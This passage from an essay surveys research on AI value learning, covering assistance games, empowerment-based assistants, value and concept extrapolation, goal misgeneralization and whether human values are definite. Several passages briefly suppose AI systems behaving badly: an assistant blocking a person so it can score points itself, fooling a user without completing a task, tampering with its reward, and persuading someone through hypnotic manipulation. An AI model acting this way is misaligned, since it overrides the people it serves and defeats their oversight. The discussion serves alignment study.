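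Shah and colleagues still called their findings mixed, because a neural network is an imprecise planner. When they replaced it with an exact planning program, inference from a perfect planner's behaviour earned 98%, compared with about 87% for the network. They judged that this loss outweighed the gain from learning the biases. Their averages favour learning more than this judgement suggests. Over all twelve kinds of people, the exact program earned only 72% on average, because it earned about 9% for two of those who acted partly at random. Learning the biases seems most useful when the alternative is an assumption that might be badly wrong.

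Biases can even make people easier to understand. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives the example of a person standing near a hole with a reward on either side. A rational person would walk away from the hole whichever reward was larger, so an AI watching them would learn nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger one. The AI benefits only if it knows the person is an optimist, so it still needs the right model of their mistakes.

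### Helping to build a house without seeing the plan

The largest test so far uses a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks. In *AssistanceZero*, a person builds a house from a transparent blueprint that the assistant can't see. The two work in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 spaces, each holding one of ten block types, counting air. Placing or breaking a block correctly earns both players 1 point, and doing so wrongly loses them 1. The goals are houses built by participants in an earlier study, and the researchers reserved some for testing. There are more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, so the assistant can't keep a separate probability for each.

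The researchers first tried PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. The assistant didn't know the plan and got most of its early placements wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. When the researchers scored it only on its own blocks and made other changes, its share of the house rose to 7%. But they warned that this way of scoring could be dangerous, since the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building and placing the blocks itself.

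Their own algorithm separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, whose neural network guides its search. Given everything both players have done so far, the network produces four things:

- a probability for each block type in each space of the finished house;
- a prediction of the person's next action;
- a set of promising actions for the assistant;
- an estimate of the total reward still to come.

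The algorithm then simulates many possible continuations. In each one, it picks an action for the assistant, draws the person's response from the prediction, and scores the result by averaging over the possible plans. Suppose the network assigns an 80% probability that an empty space should hold a brick. Placing one there has an immediate expected value of 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 1 = +0.6. At 40%, the value is −0.2, so the assistant usually does better by digging foundations or waiting until the person's actions make the plan clearer. If the person breaks a brick, the probabilities for the rest of the wall change too.

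To train this assistant, the researchers needed a simulated builder. They recorded 18 building sessions by five people and compared eight models of how people build. Two represented people as maximizing reward, one of them with some random error. These two predicted people's actions badly and completed about 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people completed 42%. Models that only imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly, and the one that predicted best completed only 17%. The most useful model combined imitation with search and completed 44%. Assistants trained with the two reward-maximizing models performed worst, which is practical evidence for Shah's earlier objection that a wrong model of human mistakes leads to bad help.

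The next table compares assistants that worked with the chosen simulated builder.

| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts what the builder will do next | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Same, then imitates a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Trained in the assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitating assistant, with the assistance-game assistant and with an expert human helper, in random order. They rated the helpfulness of the imitating assistant 1.7 on a five-point scale, the assistance-game assistant 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game assistant than alone. Participants were impressed that after they broke one or two wrong blocks,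 this assistant would remove similar ones.

The comparison probably overstates the assistance game's advantage, because the imitating assistant had only about nine recordings of a human helper to learn from. The researchers also left out full reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a system's actions and it learns to earn high ratings, because they thought people would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left. Even so, the trial is good evidence that an assistant can act sensibly while uncertain about an enormous number of possible goals, and that real people benefit.

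The paper also outlines how to train a chatbot this way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. An assistant that fooled the user without completing the task would score badly. The plan relies on the first model behaving like a person and the second judging success correctly.

### Two results from 2026 and the humans they assume

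The building assistant is not guaranteed to perform well. In July 2026, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* gave the first efficient methods with such a guarantee, for repeated games with changing preferences. The problem is hard because the two players must develop a shared code. With just ten preferences and ten actions for each player, the human can match actions to preferences in 10<sup>10</sup> ways and the assistant can respond in 10<sup>10</sup> ways, which makes 10<sup>20</sup> combinations.

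The paper avoids searching them all by treating the task as choosing a set of options with diminishing returns, for which good approximate methods already existed. Over time, the pair earns on average at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of what the best fixed code would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share, unless a widely held conjecture about the limits of computation is false. Learning can be slow, since halving the average shortfall from the 63% mark can take about 16 times as many rounds when the players have no prior agreement. It takes about four times as many if they start with a shared way to translate sequences of human actions into responses.

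These guarantees require a very cooperative human, who knows their preference in every round and chooses actions with a particular learning algorithm. The assistant also sees how much reward each round produced, which real assistants rarely learn directly. Preferences may change between rounds, but the whole sequence must be fixed before play begins, so the guarantees don't cover an assistant whose help changes what the person wants. The paper proves that learning faces fundamental limits if preferences can respond to earlier rounds.

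*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026), a second paper from the same month, examines when a robot can learn everything it needs to know from a single action. In the paper's example, a human and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the human going first. One target shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top.

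Suppose the robot starts with a 20% belief in the first shape, and the human wants that shape and places a block at the side. An ordinary inverse method treats the human as someone working alone. Such a person would always choose the side for the first shape, and would choose it half the time for the L, because either order works. The robot's belief in the first shape therefore rises only to

(0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

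The robot still expects an L and puts its block on top. If the human had placed a block on top instead, that would only have confirmed the L, so the human has no way to get the first shape. This happens whenever the robot initially gives the first shape a probability below one third, no matter how rational it thinks the human is.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that the human is trying to inform it. Someone who wanted an L would put a block on top, because that makes the goal obvious, so the robot concludes that a block at the side means the first shape. It becomes certain after one move, as long as it had given the first shape some chance, however small. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot corrigible because the human can always convey and achieve the goal. This is a narrower property than accepting correction or shutdown in general.

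The certainty depends on a perfectly rational human who reasons as the robot expects. With the 20% starting belief, a human who sends these signals gets the right shape every time. If the human acts as if alone, the informed reading does worse than the ordinary one. It always gets the first shape right but gets the L right only half the time, so it succeeds in 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60% of cases. The ordinary robot always builds an L and is right in 80%. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge the worry that robots using the informed reading are more sensitive to modelling errors, but reply that these robots also give people more control over the outcome. The reply is fair, but the extra control is little use to people who don't learn how the robot interprets their actions.

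The method also needs a separate action, or set of actions, for every goal. That is easy with two shapes, but the Minecraft game has only a little over 20,000 actions, so a single action cannot identify one of 10<sup>400</sup> houses.

### Assistance without inferring goals

All these methods need a model of how people's goals lead to their actions. The assistant in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which widens people's options instead, does without one. Its measure of a person's influence, called empowerment, is the information that their current action carries about a future state:

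*I*(action; future state | present state).

This quantity is 1 bit if a person chooses between two doors with equal probability and each leads to a different room. It is 0 if both doors are blocked, or if the assistant carries the person to the same room whichever door they choose. An assistant that maximizes this quantity will unblock the doors and let the person choose.

In *Overcooked*, the researchers paired assistants with a simulated cook that imitated human players. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with the empowering assistant, 69 with one that moved at random, and 39 with one that inferred the reward. Inferring rewards badly can therefore be worse than acting at random. The empowering assistant also outscored reward inference in two other kitchens, by 72 to 60 and 8.4 to 6.0. The researchers did not test the method with real people.

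The measure also does not always match what people want. The woman who takes cake every day scores 0 because her action is never in doubt, even if cake is what she wants. The paper gives the example of a family that decides to have a child and then has fewer places to go on holiday. An assistant that maximized only options might try to prevent this. It also matters whose options count, since an assistant could clear one cook's path by blocking another's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) uses falls in empowerment to measure this kind of lost agency.

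Some of the same researchers later applied the idea to writing code. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) reasoned that a programmer has little influence over the result while typing something predictable. They trained an assistant to complete text only while a language model gives the whole suggestion a high enough probability, and then to stop and leave the next real decision to the programmer. With a threshold of 80%, for example, it could suggest two words that each had a 90% chance (0.9<sup>2</sup> = 81%), but not a third such word.

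Eighteen people compared this assistant with an untrained version that stopped after 20 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Fourteen preferred the empowering assistant. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 for the untrained version, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of its suggestions and 6.2% of the other's, and they deleted less of what they had accepted from it. The two assistants did not differ significantly in how relevant people found their suggestions.

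The study covered only short programming puzzles, and the assistant still had to predict what people would write. But it only had to predict well enough to identify where a person's next choice was obvious, which is less demanding than modeling their values. If it was wrong, the person had to delete a few characters.

### From a house to the long-term future

The building experiment answers one common doubt about Russell's programme, that an assistant could never handle a realistic number of possible goals. It does much less to answer doubts about the mistake model, because the researchers had supplied the blueprints and so knew what every recorded person was trying to build. Shah and colleagues similarly told their AI the true rewards in most of its tasks. Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't apply in either case, since an AI that already knows some goals can learn how people pursue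 them. This method can't be used for the civilization people would want in 200 years, because nobody can give them a blueprint of it and record how they build it.

Errors are also unusually easy to correct in the building task. A misplaced block is visible immediately, the person can remove it with one action, and the assistant then revises its guess about the rest of the house. By contrast, if an AI helps a government redesign its pension system, the people best placed to notice a mistake may not retire for another 40 years, and by then many later decisions will depend on the redesign.

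The blueprint also stays fixed during construction. *The Specification Trap* warns that a reward function an AI has inferred may no longer apply once the AI has changed the environment. None of the experiments tests this, and the guarantees for repeated games do not cover preferences that change in response to the assistant's actions. The test houses were new to the assistant but came from the same collection as the training houses, so the trial provides little evidence about situations unlike any that people have experienced.

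The results support using assistance games for tasks in which people can demonstrate what they want and soon notice mistakes. This is close to what Shah meant by narrow value learning. Better evidence for the ambitious aim would be an assistant that learned from one kind of goal and then correctly inferred a very different kind. An experiment could also let the assistant's help change what people want, then check whether they later judged that it had still served them well. Neither experiment would show how an assistant performs over 200 years, but either could reveal a failure that cannot appear when the task is building houses from a fixed plan.

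## Whether an AI can ask for guidance without already knowing our values

The robot that had to bake Alice a pie could wait and ask her which filling she wanted because it already knew that the filling mattered to her and that her answer would settle the question. In 2021 and 2022, Armstrong and his collaborator Rebecca Gorman argued that a powerful AI will often lack both kinds of knowledge. They thought it could not safely ask people for guidance unless it already understood much of what they value. Shah thought an AI that sincerely wanted to help would need to understand far less.

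### Situations in which morality gives no settled answer

Armstrong and Gorman called a situation morally underdefined if people's existing values don't determine what to do in it. Armstrong's favourite comparison was the start of the American Civil War. The Constitution seemed to forbid states from seceding, but nobody had decided whether the president could stop them. Abraham Lincoln's predecessor extended the existing precedents to hold that secession was illegal but that the federal government couldn't prevent it, while Lincoln extended the same precedents to claim war powers to stop it.

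A powerful AI could create much bigger cases. Suppose it could end death by copying people's minds into computers, but the copies lost their memories over a year and could then consult them only as images and videos. People might welcome this or regard it as a catastrophe, and nobody has yet had to decide which losses would be acceptable.

Value extrapolation means extending people's values sensibly to situations like these. Armstrong and Gorman held that fully understanding it was "necessary and almost sufficient" for making AI safe. The argument that it is necessary starts from a test Yudkowsky proposed, in which an AI has to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate without destroying the world. Armstrong objected to the idea of building an AI that passes this test first and adding human values later, because such an AI, like one built to have little impact on the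 world, would have to know which effects people care about. Suppose the AI works out that its actions have slightly unbalanced the Earth and will shift the planets' orbits within a billion years. Killing everyone to correct the imbalance would be a trivial side effect compared with the mass involved.

The argument that value extrapolation is almost sufficient is weaker. Armstrong thought an AI with this skill would need only some basic information about human values. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that deciding what an AI should aim at and getting it to aim at anything in particular are separate technical problems. An AI could extend people's values correctly and still not act on them.

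### Asking people, and asking how to ask

Shah agreed that a safe AI needs some information about human values, but thought this was a very weak conclusion. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, already contained a great deal of it, and designers would have to try hard to keep it out of a superintelligent AI. He saw no reason the AI would need to know nearly all of human values, including what people would want in exotic philosophical cases.

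Armstrong asked what an AI should do if its actions will determine which of two new AI designs people deploy, and either one will lead the world into unfamiliar situations. Shah said it should act like a well-motivated personal assistant by describing the two possibilities, giving people true and useful information about the consequences, and asking them to choose. If it can predict that their choice will depend on the order of its questions, it should ask how they want it to ask. If that doesn't work, it can pick at random or take an average. In an emergency, it should act on its best guess.

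Dai responded with cases in which asking seemed not to help, including the old worry that other people's AI systems could manipulate the user. If a friend sends the user a new moral argument, the user's AI may be unable to tell whether a hostile AI has corrupted the friend. Shah thought the AI should explain the danger, perhaps offer counterarguments, and let the user decide, but the counterarguments could also mislead the user.

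Shah answered that he had been talking about a different kind of failure, in which the AI doesn't know what its user wants. For example, it might guess that the user would rather stay on Earth than explore space, and then make that choice irreversible. Asking first would prevent this. He put the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI persuasion at roughly one in a thousand, about a hundredth of the risk from AI that isn't trying to do what people want, though he called his numbers "very fake". Dai thought the latter risk was only one to five times as large as the risk from persuasion.

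Shah conceded one advantage of knowing human values fully. Someone who isn't sure whether suffering outweighs every other consideration might give in to a threat to simulate vast numbers of suffering people. If they had ruled that view out, they could refuse and use the resources the attacker demanded to create more than enough happiness to outweigh the suffering.

### Moving six centimetres

In December 2021, Armstrong and Gorman replied to Shah in *Are there alternative to solving value transfer and extrapolation?* They argued mainly that his proposal depends on the AI being well-motivated. A superintelligent AI that wished people harm would look for ways around any rule about asking them. An AI that wanted only to obey the rule might fill the universe with pseudo-humans who constantly gave it feedback. The AI therefore has to care about the purpose of asking, which Armstrong and Gorman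 thought required a lot of knowledge about values.

Even knowing when to ask is difficult. "Shall I move six cm to the right?" is usually a pointless question, but it is vital if there is a cat between the AI and the wall. Always asking isn't practical. If a household robot made 10,000 small movements a day and took five seconds to ask about each, it would spend almost 14 hours a day asking, so it has to pick out the movements people would care about.

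The AI also has to phrase its questions so that the answers reflect what people really prefer, and then work out from the answers what they value, which requires assumptions about how people's words relate to their values. Shah's suggestion of going up a level, to discuss how to ask, raises the same problem, because the AI has to recognize when an ambiguity is important enough to justify it. Armstrong and Gorman considered a rule that the AI should do this whenever it could get the person to give any answer it liked. But this rule depends on the AI's abilities and ignores what is at stake, so a sufficiently persuasive AI would have to discuss how to ask about every movement of six centimetres.

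The cat example shows that an AI needs some knowledge of human values, but not that it needs to extend them to strange new situations. A robot can learn from ordinary life that people mind if it crushes a cat. The argument is more convincing when the AI meets something new, because it can't ask about everything new. On AXRP, Filan gave the example of the Bitcoin blockchain, a record of transactions that reaches a new length almost every day. An AI could in principle consider whether people's values will reverse when it reaches a certain length. Armstrong answered that nothing in people's preferences suggests this, and that most people would say they didn't want their values to work that way. But he accepted that people use their own judgement to tell that the blockchain's length is irrelevant and that, for example, everyone losing consciousness matters.

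An AI needs some grasp of human values to choose which questions to ask. But recognizing that a question may be important is easier than answering it. Most people would suspect that imperfect copies of minds raise serious moral problems, even if they had no idea what to do about them, and an AI could have the same suspicion.

Armstrong and Gorman agreed that an AI doesn't need to know all human values, as long as it has enough assumptions to work out more when it needs to. They also suggested combining the approaches, since other methods of value learning might make an AI well-motivated enough to ask good questions, and the answers could then improve its understanding of people's values.

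### Helping a friend and helping an alien

Shah's counterexample was that Alice can help her friend Bob, and decide when and how to consult him, without knowing what he would value after ideal reflection. She may manage this only because they are both human, so Shah also imagined her helping an alien. He thought she would make some mistakes but presumably no catastrophic ones, unless the alien had very unusual values, such as believing that the worst possible universe is one in which anybody ever says a certain word.

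Armstrong doubted that Alice could help a sufficiently strange alien, because she would interpret everything it said and did using human assumptions. Shah replied that she should first learn the alien's theory of mind, meaning how its words and actions relate to what it wants, and be very conservative until she had. Despite Armstrong's result with Mindermann, he would be surprised if a very intelligent Alice couldn't learn this.

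Armstrong developed his doubt in a story about Alice, an alien who studies humans. Members of her species are most sincere when they speak in public with strong emotion, and she concludes that humans are the same. She finds plenty of evidence for this. For example, people praise the powerful in public and mock them in private, but their behaviour matches the praise because they go out of their way to serve the powerful.

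It is hard to correct her. If someone calmly explains her mistake in private, she discounts the explanation because it is calm and private. She may even agree, since she thinks agreeing in private is merely good manners. If people make the same point in an emotional public speech, she notices that they planned it calmly and decides that such speeches are as insincere as private conversation. She is right that the two are about equally sincere, but learning this makes her misunderstanding worse because she already believes private conversation is insincere.

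A commenter was surprised by her confidence, having expected an unlearnable mind to leave her too uncertain to act. The reply was that she might predict human behaviour better than people do themselves. Her confidence is a problem for Shah's advice because it would lead her to stop being conservative, just as a confident robot stops deferring to a person with an off switch.

Another commenter thought the situation in the story was unlikely to arise with AI. Designers have to give an AI some labelled examples of good and bad outcomes anyway, and these would presumably show it which statements to trust. They can build an assumption into an AI or train it to make one, whereas people can only try to persuade the alien. Designers would still have to choose the right assumptions, and Armstrong left open whether a few simple ones would be enough or an AI would need many subtle ones.

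### Byrnes's alternative

Byrnes, whose position Shah considered similar to his own, proposed an AI that avoids anything people might find even slightly unacceptable. It could still make its supervisor a cup of tea. In a trolley problem, where somebody dies whichever option it takes, it would find neither option clearly acceptable, so it would do nothing and let its supervisor act.

The AI would test every plan before acting. For example, a plan might pass only if it was less than a 1% match for the idea "I'm causing destruction" and less than a 1% match for the idea that the supervisor wouldn't like it. If no plan passed, the AI would do nothing, so people could not use it for tasks where inaction is dangerous, such as driving a car or running an electricity grid. To keep it from getting permanently stuck, designers would give it a motive to look for evidence that a doubtful plan was acceptable,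 which would probably include consulting its supervisor.

Byrnes did not want the AI to word its own questions, since it might word them to get the answer it wanted. Instead, the AI would press a button that sent the supervisor data about its internal workings. The supervisor would inspect the data with interpretability tools, which translate those workings into something people can understand, and adjust the AI's motivation. This proposal takes Armstrong and Gorman's worry about phrasing seriously, but it requires tools good enough for people to follow the plans of an AI far more capable than they are.

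Byrnes also denied that teaching an AI what people find acceptable would be almost as much work as teaching it everything they value. An AI could learn prevailing norms from YouTube videos. If the norms were more complicated, it would have to watch more videos, but making it want to follow them would be no harder.

Armstrong and Gorman took Byrnes to mean that an AI should act in ways that typical people judge to be good, both in the actions themselves and in their consequences. They objected that a superhuman AI could meet this standard by very unusual means. It might persuade someone to do something reasonable by showing them an ordinary explanatory video whose colour scheme happened to hypnotize that particular viewer. Anyone who checked would see only that a convincing video had persuaded someone.

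Byrnes replied that the criticism was aimed at the wrong version. It seemed to concern a version in which people grade the AI's actions and training rewards it for high grades. Byrnes agreed that without further techniques, such an AI would probably learn to appear helpful or tamper with its reward. In the version Byrnes preferred, the AI first learns the human concept of being helpful and following norms, and then acts only when its plan matches this concept. It tests the whole plan as it understands it. An AI that chose the colours for their hypnotic effect would know that this was its reason, so the plan would fail the test.

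This deals with the video, provided the AI has learned the right concept and its designers can make it act on that concept. A commenter had warned that if people write the tests by hand, an AI searching for plans that pass them will find ones that violate some criterion nobody wrote down. A concept learned from videos of ordinary life may have gaps too. Hypnosis is a fairly easy case because people already have a word for it and mostly agree that it is a bad way to win an argument. People have no comparable norms about copied minds for an AI to learn.

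In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) defends a related hope against Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Carlsmith argues that an AI with alien motives can be safe if it behaves well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, a weaker requirement than extending human values to every possible future. Carlsmith admits that this does not answer every concern, because an AI with long-term aims of its own might look for the nearest harmful strategy that its other motives permit.

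### Concept extrapolation

Armstrong wanted to study directly how an AI could extend its concepts. In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with the concept of death. People used to define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always went together. A police AI using that definition today would arrest heart transplant surgeons. Armstrong calls this model splintering, where the features a concept refers to stop occurring together because the world has changed. Concept extrapolation extends the concept to the new conditions while preserving as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is important to people's values, this is called value extrapolation.

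A concept can have more than one reasonable extension. Armstrong told AXRP that the everyday idea of temperature has led both to the quantity physicists measure and to the study of how heat feels. He saw no theoretical guarantee that extending human values would succeed, or that it would fail. One of his favourite examples of success was the extension of "all men are created equal" to votes for women. He also regarded corrigibility as an extrapolation from human examples of a well-intentioned assistant to a superhuman AI. If he is right, the well-motivated assistant in Shah's proposal is also a concept that an AI would have to extend correctly.

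Armstrong and Gorman founded a company, Aligned AI, to work on the problem. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Aligned AI* describes it as a benefit corporation launched in February 2022. Armstrong said it would develop solutions and distribute them to the organizations building powerful AI.

One of its first projects was a benchmark made of pictures of faces. In the labelled pictures, every smiling face has the word HAPPY written on it, and every unsmiling face has SAD. A program trained on these pictures could learn to recognize expressions or read the words, since both fit the labels perfectly. If it sees a smiling face with the word SAD, it may go by the word because the word is more prominent.

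Aligned AI wanted a program to detect the ambiguity and produce two classifiers, one for expressions and one for words. The program does this with unlabelled pictures, some of which combine a smile with SAD or an unsmiling face with HAPPY. It can then ask a person about one of these mixed pictures. The answer shows which classifier the person wanted, whereas an ordinary request for a label would settle only that picture.

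A method is better if it needs fewer mixed pictures. Aligned AI's method scored 92.5% when mixed pictures made up a tenth of the unlabelled set, and averaged about 90% as their share varied from 0 to 30%. These scores are less impressive than they seem, because a method that behaves mostly at random can reach 75%.

One reader thought the task was closer to sorting pictures into groups than to coping with a new situation. A program could divide the unlabelled pictures into four clusters and use the labelled ones to identify two of them. The benchmark also specifies in advance that there are two classifiers to find. Armstrong said on the AXRP podcast that this number reflects a human judgement about which features matter. A picture of one zero above another has hundreds of features, because a program could recognize it from any small piece of either curve. Only further data can show which of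 these features can occur without the others.

Armstrong thought the harder problem was getting the right extrapolation onto the list of candidates, and he called asking a human "a practical stopgap for current systems". If he is right, asking people to choose will fail when the AI leaves out the option they would want, unless they think of it themselves.

### A coin that is not where it used to be

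The company later tested its method on CoinRun, a simple video game where the player must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (*CoinRun*, 2023) trained an agent on 100,000 levels in which the coin was always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent had learned to go right, and it picked up the coin only if the coin was on the way.

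Their own algorithm, ACE, first explored 50 of the new levels without any reward. It used what it saw to produce two candidate reward functions, one for going right and one for getting the coin. A "prudent" version of the agent maximized the average of the two. Another version showed a person a picture typical of a high score under each function, asked which was correct, and then trained on the new levels with the chosen function as its reward. The table gives the results on 50,000 further levels.

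| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over moving right at random |
|---|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% | – |
| Standard training | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| ACE, maximizing the average | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right-hand wall forever with the coin in view behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. But the best agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The test covered only one game, and the algorithm is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily tell why it worked. The question the person had to answer was also very easy, because the designers had always known they wanted the coin. In a morally underdefined situation, the person asked may not know what they want either.

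A simpler remedy for this game is to vary the coin's position during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), on which Shah was the lead author, agents that trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of a level learned to find them anywhere in the level. This works when designers know in advance which features that occur together in training might later occur separately. Before heart transplants, few people would have thought to train an AI on patients whose hearts had stopped but who would be walking about the next day.

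Armstrong and colleagues hoped to extend ACE to other problems and eventually have the agent choose the right reward function itself. No public results of that kind seem to have appeared by late 2026. By February 2025, Aligned AI's founders were working on a more immediate problem, screening out harmful chatbot prompts, in *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025). In November 2025, the company was promoting a podcast in which Gorman discussed how technology companies keep their models opaque (Aligned AI, 2025).

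*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the training environment fits both the intended goal and a substantially different one, training may produce an agent that capably pursues the wrong goal in other environments. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) trains agents on the rare situations in which the two goals call for different actions, but assumes that designers can supply a reliable reward there. It leaves cases in which the true goal is itself underspecified to future work. Decisions about imperfect copies of minds would be such a case, because designers can't reliably reward the right decision until people have settled what it is.

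## Whether people have values definite enough to learn

Designers could wait for people to decide how to treat imperfect copies of minds and then find that nothing in people's values determines the answer. That would be awkward both for Shah's critics, who want an AI to know what people really value, and for Shah, because even a narrow system has to work out what its user wants.

### The search for one true utility function

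The doubt goes back to Dai's comment on *What is ambitious value learning?* that different lives would give people different values. Shah replied that for anyone who believes this, the search for the true human utility function looks "doomed". He thought the same of any design in which an AI maximizes expected utility.

He suggested limiting the problem by starting from people as they are now. The AI would treat all of a person's memories so far as part of that person, then study how they respond to new experiences. One commenter was content with this and thought it trivially true that they would have different values if they had read Yudkowsky before the philosopher Peter Singer instead of after, but that is now part of who they are. The future is harder, because the arguments a person hears next could still change their values. The commenter identified strongly with their considered life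 goals and hoped that the order of arguments would rarely make something very important to them completely unimportant.

Shah proposed ranking all courses of action and aiming for the best, but the commenter found "best" just as obscure as "true". Anyone ranking whole futures would face many difficult judgement calls and worry about getting them wrong, but could not describe the standard they were worried about missing. Shah agreed that he was making a claim about what ought to happen. He still thought that some best way of making those calls exists in principle, though it could depend on people's own judgement. But if it does, it may also depend on which experiences shaped that judgement, which was Dai's original objection.

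Another suggestion was that experience might change values in regular ways, so that an AI could learn the whole range of values people might come to have. Suppose 60% of the lives open to someone would lead them to value adventure over security, and 40% would lead to the reverse. An AI could know this and still not know which ranking to promote.

A commenter mentioned Eric Drexler's argument that enormous gains are possible by the standards of every human value system, even though those systems conflict. Shah agreed, but said that by a "true" utility function he meant a single function whose perfect maximization leads to the best outcome. Drexler's argument may be the best one for people who still want to learn human values. They can look for a future that almost everyone would welcome instead of the best one.

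### People as they want to be modelled

Charlie Steiner, who also works on value learning, accepted that there is no true utility function and saw this as a reason to change the goal. In a comment on Armstrong's 2019 agenda for constructing a person's utility function, Steiner argued that the function exists in the AI's model of a person, not inside the person. In his view, people are clusters of atoms and have preferences only under some simplified description. Once designers have chosen a description and a method, the AI has no further "actual preferences" to check its answer against. It can only do its best to model people as they want to be modelled.

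Armstrong replied that this was one of the reasons he spoke of synthesizing a utility function, not learning one. Steiner worried that beginning every explanation by saying that humans have no actual preferences would be bad publicity. Armstrong suggested saying instead that humans have no *consistent* preferences, and that the AI looks for a good approximation. Their positions differ slightly. Armstrong thinks that a person's mind contains many small judgements, which an AI can read correctly or incorrectly, while Steiner thinks that even finding those judgements requires a choice about how to describe the person.

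Steiner explained why the choice matters in *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*. Someone who wants to stay healthy does not specify what each organ should be doing. With present technology, an AI that protected the person's health and one that preserved the current state of their organs might give the same advice. With better technology, the first might turn the person into a cyborg, while the second would not. Rewarding the AI for accurate predictions doesn't help it choose between these goals, because it can often predict people better by describing them in finer physical detail, and such descriptions don't include the word "healthy".

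A commenter objected that people's brains differ too, yet travellers learn the values of foreigners reasonably well. Steiner answered that people who agree on every everyday case can still end up far apart when they extend their values to unfamiliar ones. In the same discussion, Steiner described a program that learns to convert handwritten numbers from 0 to 20 into binary and then has to convert 33. The right answer is 100001, whether or not the program finds it. If Steiner is right about values, there is no such right answer when a person has to extend their values to a situation far outside their experience.

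### What would count as getting it wrong

If people have no definite values, it is not obvious how an AI could be mistaken about them. Armstrong raised this puzzle about the method in his own agenda. The method defines a person's utility function as a synthesis of their preferences, so it seems odd to call the result a disaster. The only standard for judging it is what people prefer, and the procedure has supposedly included that already. Armstrong answered that some judgements concern the whole result and lose their point if the procedure turns them into one more weighted preference. He wanted people to keep a small number of these judgements outside the procedure and use them to check the function.

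Steiner gave a different answer in *Goodhart*, the last of a series of posts about Goodhart's law. Under this law, a measure tends to stop tracking what people want once somebody tries hard to maximize it. For example, trainers who reward dolphins for each piece of rubbish they collect may teach them to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. The trainers know they wanted a clean pool, so they can easily say what went wrong. Many arguments about value learning treat human values like the clean pool, as a fixed target that the AI's estimate will always slightly miss.

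Steiner instead compares reasonable models of the same person with one another. An AI behaves badly if it models people in a way they would object to, settles disagreements between the models in a way they dislike, or pushes the world into a state where it no longer makes sense to describe people as having preferences. Steiner admits that this standard refers to itself, since an AI has to model people to learn how they want it to model them, but finds that acceptable.

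The circularity could cause trouble, though. Suppose one model of Maria relies mainly on what she says after careful thought, and infers that she wants others to judge her by her considered opinions. Another relies mainly on what she does, and infers that she hates people second-guessing her choices. Each model passes the test according to the preferences it attributes to her. Steiner would allow both, which is harmless as long as they recommend similar things. Steiner would want the AI to avoid situations where they conflict badly, on the grounds that avoiding these weird situations would not mean missing some wonderful future. A commenter pointed out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, particularly if people want AI to invent new technologies.

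Another commenter on the series argued that the absence of true values makes the problem worse, since Goodhart's law is supposed to show that optimizing an estimate is dangerous even in the best case, where a correct target exists. Steiner can answer that the target is bigger, because an AI only has to land "somewhere in the fuzzy blob of values" that people could reasonably attribute to themselves. Both seem to be right, since a large, blurred target is easier to hit but makes it harder to tell whether the AI has hit it.

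Even if human values are too vague to identify a single best future, they still rule out a great deal, since almost everyone can agree that most possible futures are terrible. In a later debate, a sceptic doubted that human values are coherent, and an opponent invited the sceptic to hand over all the money in their bank account. The sceptic declined, explaining that they had preferences now but doubted that these pointed to a single idealized answer. Another participant thought that picking at random among the many worlds people would love would be an excellent result.

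### Values without a common scale

People may also have values that no utility function can represent, even at a single moment. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* gives the example of someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither country without thinking the two equally good, which philosophers call a preferential gap.

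D is the democratic country, S is the secure one, and D+ is D with a slightly lower risk of poverty. The person prefers D+ to D but can't rank either against S. A utility function gives each option a number, and it ranks one option above another unless their numbers are equal. To leave D and D+ both unranked against S, *U*(D) and *U*(D+) must both equal *U*(S), and therefore each other. But the person prefers D+ to D, so *U*(D+) must also be greater than *U*(D), which is impossible.

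Giving each option two numbers solves this. If the numbers stand for freedom and security, D could be (9, 2), D+ could be (9, 3) and S could be (2, 9). D+ beats D because it is better in one respect and no worse in the other, and neither of them beats S. *The Specification Trap* accepts that this is an improvement but objects that an AI still has to choose when it acts. If it gives freedom a weight of *w* and security a weight of 1 − *w*, the totals are

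D: 9*w* + 2(1 − *w*) = 2 + 7*w*

S: 2*w* + 9(1 − *w*) = 9 − 7*w*.

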